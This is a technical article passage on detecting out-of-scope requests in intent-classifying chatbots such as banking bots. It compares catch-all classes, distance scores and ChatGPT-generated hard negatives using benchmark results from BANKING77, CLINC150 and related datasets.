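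Both methods rejected supported requests far more often than unsupported ones. The rates in the first column are likely to be too high for live traffic, because a model's rewordings probably share a style that makes them easier to detect than the varied phrasing of real customers. But distance scores respond to any difference from the calibration messages, even if only the wording differs. Before relying on a distance score, a developer should test it on a few hundred supported requests from actual users, which would be enough to reveal a failure of this size.

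## Whether a generic class recognises intents it has never seen

A small generic class wrongly captures few supported requests. It is much more doubtful that the class catches unsupported requests about the bot's own business, because none of its training examples resemble them.

### What an ideal catch-all class learns

Let $p(x)$ be the density of supported requests at a message $x$, which is high if many in-scope training messages resemble it, and let $q(x)$ be the density of generic text. If generic text makes up a share $\pi$ of the training data, an ideal classifier gives the catch-all class the probability

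$$P(\text{catch-all} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\,q(x)}{\pi\,q(x) + (1-\pi)\,p(x)}$$

This is the share of generic text among the training examples that look like $x$. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) derives the result for image classifiers with a catch-all class, which it calls a "background class".

Suppose a tenth of a banking bot's training data is generic text. If a sentence about volcanoes has $p = 0.0001$ and $q = 0.01$, the catch-all's probability is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.00009), or 0.92. A question about the limit on topping up an account, which the bot doesn't support, might have $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.0001$. The catch-all's probability is then 0.00001/(0.00001 + 0.009), or 0.001, and the supported intents get the other 0.999. Even if 77 intents shared that equally, each would have 0.013, more than ten times the catch-all's probability,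 so the bot would run one of its scripts.

Only the ratio of the densities matters. If the top-up question were unlike almost everything in training, with $p = 0.000001$ and $q = 0.00000001$, the catch-all would still get a probability of 0.001. So an ideal catch-all class detects only that a message is more typical of generic text than of supported requests, not that it is new. Enlarging the class barely helps, since it would need a hundred generic sentences for every in-scope message to reach a probability of 0.5 on the top-up question.

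Out-of-domain messages can also be misclassified. "How are my sports teams doing" shares its topic with encyclopedia articles about football but its form with banking queries, so either density could be larger.

The formula describes a classifier with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that real training may approach this ideal extremely slowly, and that each method has built-in tendencies. The formula is also undefined where both densities are zero, so the result for a message unlike any training text depends on how the network generalises.

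The test used images. The supported classes were the ten in CIFAR-10, and the examples for the catch-all class came from OpenImages, a large and varied collection of photographs. CIFAR-100 represents the unseen intents because its small photographs are in the same style as CIFAR-10's but show other things. The table gives FPR95 (lower is better).

| Unsupported test images | Ordinary classifier, top probability | Classifier with catch-all, catch-all's probability | Classifier with catch-all, top supported probability |
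|---|---|---|---|
| More OpenImages photographs | 63.7% | 0.05% | 1.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 47.9% | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| Celebrity faces | 76.0% | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 72.0% | 55.2% |

The catch-all class generalised well to images of house numbers and faces. On CIFAR-100, however, its probability was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than an ordinary classifier with no catch-all class. The highest probability among the supported classes did better there, because it is low if the image resembles the catch-all's examples or if no supported class clearly fits. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend it as the safest choice in an unknown situation. For a chatbot, that means keeping a threshold on the probability of the top supported intent even after adding a generic class.

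### What pretraining could change

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) popularised the idea that training a network on outliers of one kind teaches it to reject others. Their image classifiers rejected kinds of images absent from training far better after fine-tuning on a separate collection of outliers. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues found in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) that relatively few random images were enough to beat specialised methods on an ImageNet benchmark, and that even a single well-chosen outlier gave an AUROC of 79.3%.

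A chatbot's classifier could generalise in the same way if its encoder already grouped unrelated text together and kept it apart from banking messages. Pre-trained encoders seem to sort text by domain. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) used RoBERTa without fine-tuning to measure how far new texts lay from a set of newsgroup posts. This distance perfectly separated (AUROC 1.000) the newsgroup posts from six of seven other collections, including CLINC150.

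They then split a single collection of news items, treating some topics as supported and the rest as unsupported. The AUROC dropped to 0.816 with the nearest-neighbour distance and to 0.550, little better than guessing, with the Mahalanobis distance. Fine-tuning on the supported topics raised these figures to 0.925 and 0.877, but it worsened the separation between domains. Uppaal and colleagues explain that fine-tuning splits the domain's single large cluster into one per class, and text from other domains then tends to fall between them.

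None of these tests included a catch-all class, but they suggest how pretraining might affect one. It probably helps the class learn something like "not about banking", which would cover a football question unlike any of its examples. It does not teach the encoder to group a question about top-up limits with those examples, because that question is about banking. This fits the ablation by Zhan and colleagues, in which a pre-trained BERT missed most messages from hidden intents when its catch-all class was trained only on open-domain sentences.

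The kind of pretraining matters too. Rashwan and colleagues compared two options for one of DROID's two encoders, in a test with 25% of BANKING77's intents known. Using an encoder adapted to unlabelled messages from CLINC150, instead of one based on RoBERTa's general training, raised F1 from 67.0 to 89.2 on known intents and from 86.6 to 94.2 on unknown messages. The gain on unknown messages may be slightly overstated, because about a third of them were out-of-scope queries from CLINC150, the same source as the adaptation text.

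Using a network's internal activations hasn't solved the problem either. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a method that rejects messages whose activations change unusually from layer to layer. The method had much more trouble detecting unsupported messages when they came from the same dataset as the supported ones, because different intents shared large parts of their activation patterns.

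A few relevant examples can make up for this. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021), a pre-trained image network reached an AUROC of about 99% on unsupported classes similar to the supported ones when given one to ten examples of each unsupported class. Those examples came from the same classes used in the test, so the result is encouraging mainly for developers who can foresee an unsupported request and write a few examples of it. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) also supports choosing outliers that resemble the supported classes. Networks trained on outliers of this kind detected unsupported images best, those trained on house numbers did worse, and those trained without outliers did worst.

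### Keyword-sharing messages from ChatGPT

Li, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, generated out-of-scope messages that share keywords with in-scope ones for the CLINC150, BANKING77, ATIS, SNIPS and HWU64 datasets. HWU64 contains requests to a home assistant.

For each intent, they collected the five most frequent words in its training messages, leaving out very short words and common ones such as "the". They showed ChatGPT the intent's name and five of its messages, then asked for a question that contained two of the five words but was unrelated to the intent. Two words worked best, because questions with one word looked less like real requests, and with three or more, ChatGPT often left a word out or wrote something in-scope. For example, the keywords for BANKING77's intent about the arrival of a new card include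 "track" and "sent", which ChatGPT used to write "can i track my sent documents".

Four questions for each of the ten possible pairs make 40 per intent, which matches the 6,000 questions for CLINC150's 150 intents. BANKING77 has 1,440 questions, enough for 36 intents, so the questions apparently cover about half of its 77.

ChatGPT then checked whether each of the 11,080 questions it had written was about the intent that question was supposed to avoid, and kept the 8,172 that were not. Next it compared these with the names of all the other intents in the dataset, which left 3,779. Li, Larson and Leach read the remaining questions and removed 47 that were in-scope, leaving 3,732. About half of the questions for BANKING77 were kept, but only 16% of those for HWU64.

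Losing two thirds of the questions shows how difficult it is to write hard negatives for a bot that does many things. It may also mean that ChatGPT was too strict. The manual check covered only the questions ChatGPT had kept, so we don't know how many good ones it discarded. If ChatGPT tended to discard borderline cases, the remaining set is easier than it should be.

The set also includes messages that use an intent's keywords with their usual meaning but ask for a different service. One is "Can i book a reservation for the flight", written for a SNIPS intent about restaurants. It is closer to an unseen intent than the paper's opening example, "How do I balance on the river bank?", which uses its keywords with another meaning.

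Li, Larson and Leach first trained BERT on in-scope messages only and used its top probability as the score. On BANKING77, a threshold that accepted 95% of supported requests also accepted 64% of the keyword-sharing messages, but 21% of the general ones, which were CLINC150's out-of-scope queries.

They then added an out-of-scope label and trained it on general messages, keyword-sharing messages or both, using 80% of each set and keeping the rest for testing. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of test message.

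| Dataset | Test messages | No out-of-scope training | Trained on general messages | Trained on keyword-sharing messages | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | General | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.989 | 0.996 |
| BANKING77 | Keyword-sharing | 0.810 | 0.874 | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| CLINC150 | General | 0.968 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| CLINC150 | Keyword-sharing | 0.914 | 0.916 | 0.988 | 0.990 |
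| ATIS | General | 0.964 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| ATIS | Keyword-sharing | 0.953 | 0.974 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| SNIPS | General | 0.956 | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | Keyword-sharing | 0.864 | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| HWU64 | General | 0.921 | 0.965 | 0.924 | 0.961 |
| HWU64 | Keyword-sharing | 0.917 | 0.927 | 0.985 | 0.986 |

On BANKING77, training on general messages almost solved the problem for other general messages but helped much less with keyword-sharing ones. A random keyword-sharing message scored higher than a random supported request 19% of the time before this training and 13% of the time afterwards. On CLINC150, the figure fell only from 9% to 8%. The general messages were also better training data than a generic class normally has, because crowd workers wrote them as requests to an assistant, so encyclopedia sentences would probably do no better.

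Training on hard negatives didn't always help much with general messages. It helped on BANKING77 and CLINC150, but it raised the AUROC for general messages only from 0.921 to 0.924 on HWU64 and from 0.956 to 0.968 on SNIPS. Training on general messages raised it to 0.965 on HWU64 and 0.999 on SNIPS. Li, Larson and Leach conclude that hard negatives alone aren't enough for these two datasets. Training on both kinds worked well on all five datasets. The SNIPS figures are shaky, since 20% of its 90 keyword-sharing messages is only 18.

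The near-perfect scores on keyword-sharing messages are probably inflated. ChatGPT wrote the training and test questions from the same prompts, so unless the split kept questions made from the same two keywords together, they will often have ended up in both sets. BERT could therefore learn ChatGPT's phrasing, or a few telltale word pairs, without learning when "balance" has nothing to do with money. ShufText's test of its generic class on more Wikipedia sentences had the same weakness. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* similarly advises caution when using synthetic examples in production because they can introduce spurious correlations.

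The general messages partly answer this objection, because crowd workers wrote them, not ChatGPT. Training on ChatGPT's questions improved the AUROC on these messages for all five datasets, so the classifier must have learned something besides ChatGPT's style. It is unknown how much that helps with real customers' keyword-sharing messages. Li, Larson and Leach acknowledge that traffic in a deployed bot may not resemble their data. They also don't report in-scope accuracy with the extra label, although training on a class full of messages containing "card" and "sent" might well make the classifier label some genuine requests as out-of-domain.

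### Unseen intents in the bot's own domain

Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues tested unseen intents more directly. They hid 27 of BANKING77's intents and five of the 15 intents in each of CLINC150's banking and credit card domains. In each CLINC150 domain, they chose five intents that resembled some of the remaining ten. For example, the classifier learned requests for the amount of a bill but not requests for its due date.

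The experiments used a threshold and no out-of-scope training data, so the results show how well an encoder separates out-of-scope messages before a developer adds a catch-all class. The table gives RoBERTa's results with ten training messages per intent. Each cell lists the result for out-of-domain messages first, then the result for unseen intents.

| Supported intents | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | Out-of-scope precision |
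|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 banking | 89.2% / 76.6% | 95.6% / 86.4% | 95.4% / 72.7% |
| CLINC150 credit cards | 87.5% / 81.0% | 94.6% / 83.9% | 94.0% / 75.8% |
| BANKING77 | 70.3% / 59.7% | 94.0% / 79.1% | 73.3% / 55.8% |

All three measures are worse for unseen intents. On CLINC150, part of the gap in precision arises because the out-of-domain test contains 1,000 out-of-domain messages, while the unseen-intent test contains only 350 messages from unseen intents. On BANKING77 the numbers are nearly equal (1,000 and 1,080), so the comparison is fair. There, precision and recall imply that the bot wrongly rejected about 340 of the 2,000 supported requests in the out-of-domain test and about 680 in the unseen-intent test.

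Even these results are somewhat inflated, because Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold on other messages from the same hidden intents. A developer can't do that for requests nobody has thought of yet.

Shared vocabulary is an obvious possible cause, and they tested it by masking words. They trained RoBERTa on all the in-scope banking data and found the three pairs of hidden and supported intents that it confused most. For each pair, they masked the five most frequent shared words in the validation messages. For the pair about a bill's due date and its amount, these were "bill", "pay", "need", "know" and "due".

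Most of the confusion remained. In one message about a due date, the only informative words left were "what day" and "my water", but RoBERTa still assigned it to the bill-amount intent with a probability of 0.84.

Keywords can't be the whole cause, but they could still be a large part of it. Hiding five words leaves others that may point to the same intent. For example, customers who ask about a water bill presumably mention water whether they want the date or the amount. Zhang and colleagues didn't hide the top ten or fifteen words, because hiding five already removed much of the text in many messages. RoBERTa also had no "none of these" option, so it had to spread its probability over the ten supported intents however little of the message was left.

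The density formula predicts that a generic class won't help here. A message about paying a water bill by a certain day is far more typical of a banking bot's training data than of an encyclopedia, with or without the word "bill". Zhang and colleagues also saw no promising gains from training on contrasting pairs of messages, which pulls those with the same intent together.

*Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, a 2023 paper from IBM's Watson team, shows the opposite failure. It uses eight public collections, split into 13 test sets. Where these lacked suitable out-of-scope messages, the team relabelled some intents, making up about a quarter of the training data, as out-of-scope. A catch-all class trained almost entirely on such in-domain examples recognised 93% of new messages from the same intents but only 33% of out-of-domain messages. In-scope accuracy was about 90% in both tests.

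The 93% shows that a catch-all class can learn to recognise requests very close to the supported ones if it is trained on examples of them. It isn't evidence about unseen intents, because the same out-of-scope intents appear in training and test. The 33% may slightly understate how well the class works, because three of the eight test sets behind it come from HINT3, whose out-of-scope messages include many about the company's own business.

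IBM's alternative multiplies the intent classifier's scores by a factor that shrinks as the message gets further from its nearest training example. The factor is even smaller if that example is out-of-scope. If the top intent has a score of 0.9 and the distance is 0.8, the final score is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, just below the product's default threshold of 0.2, so the bot rejects the message.

| Test messages | Method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
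|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope and in-domain out-of-scope | Catch-all class | 90.4% | 92.8% |
| In-scope and in-domain out-of-scope | Scores reduced by distance | 88.0% | 80.8% |
| In-scope and out-of-domain | Catch-all class | 89.4% | 32.7% |
| In-scope and out-of-domain | Scores reduced by distance | 85.7% | 71.4% |

Using the distance more than doubled recall on out-of-domain messages but lowered in-scope accuracy by about four points. On the three HINT3 bots, with all out-of-scope messages included, its recall was only 55%, compared with 41% for the catch-all class.

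### Intents added after launch

If a developer later adds support for an unseen intent, some hard negatives already in the generic class may then have the wrong label.

Suppose a bank chatbot's catch-all class contains 40 questions about top-up limits because the bot had no script for them. The bank then writes the script and adds 15 training messages for the new intent. If the two groups look alike, 40 of the 55 training messages of this kind have the catch-all label, and an ideal classifier gives the catch-all a probability of 0.73. The bot would almost always keep sending customers the fallback reply instead of running the new script.

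Developers therefore need to search the catch-all class each time they add an intent, much as Google Cloud advises for Dialogflow's negative examples. The same applies to the method of Li, Larson and Leach, because ChatGPT's second check compares each question only with the current intents. More than half of the questions that passed the first check failed this one, so a longer list of intents would disqualify more of them. The question about booking a flight would stop being a valid negative once the bot started to sell flights.

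Generic text needs no such checking, and neither does a prompted language model.

Teaching a classifier new intents can also weaken its ability to reject messages that fit none. In *Does Personalization Break Trust?*, Prajapati and Pushp (2026) studied voice assistants that learn a user's personal commands on the device. They trained DistilBERT on a set of base intents, then taught it new ones from five examples each using LoRA, which freezes the encoder's weights and trains small additional matrices. They used the classifier's top probability to decide which messages to reject, and had no catch-all class.

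The table gives the AUROC for rejection. MASSIVE is a collection of requests to Amazon's assistant. The last column shows how many of the wrongly accepted out-of-scope messages were assigned to a new intent, and the share expected by chance.

| Dataset | Before new intents | After | After, with Mahalanobis distance | Wrongly accepted messages assigned to new intents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.964 | 0.886 | 0.970 | 68% (chance 3%) |
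| BANKING77 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.878 | 54% (chance 8%) |
| HWU64 | 0.866 | 0.769 | 0.868 | 55% (chance 9%) |
| SNIPS | 0.945 | 0.687 | 0.874 | 90% (chance 33%) |
| MASSIVE | 0.842 | 0.787 | 0.847 | 32% (chance 10%) |

Rejection of out-of-domain messages got worse on every dataset, most of all on SNIPS, where two new intents are a big change to a bot with seven in total. Only CLINC150 has its own out-of-scope queries, so the test on the other four datasets used intents held out from the same collection.

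Much of the damage is in the score rather than the encoder. When Prajapati and Pushp used the Mahalanobis distance both before and after the update, the fall shrank from 0.078 to 0.004 on CLINC150 and from 0.067 to 0.027 on BANKING77. Changing the score after the update clearly improved results on CLINC150, SNIPS and MASSIVE. The averages were also higher on the other two datasets, but the five runs varied too much to be sure of an improvement. Computing the distance took about 2 milliseconds per message on one processor core, which is fast enough for a conversation.

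Accuracy on the old intents fell by 8 to 31 points on every dataset, with either score. Prajapati and Pushp describe in-scope accuracy as preserved, but this holds only for the new intents.

The training data probably explain much of both problems. The update used only examples of the new intents, so the classifier never learned when to give those intents low scores. Retraining on old and new intents together should reduce both problems, and developers could include the same generic sentences each time without checking their labels. Prajapati and Pushp didn't try this, so their results don't show how much a generic class would help the classifier keep rejecting out-of-domain messages during such an update.
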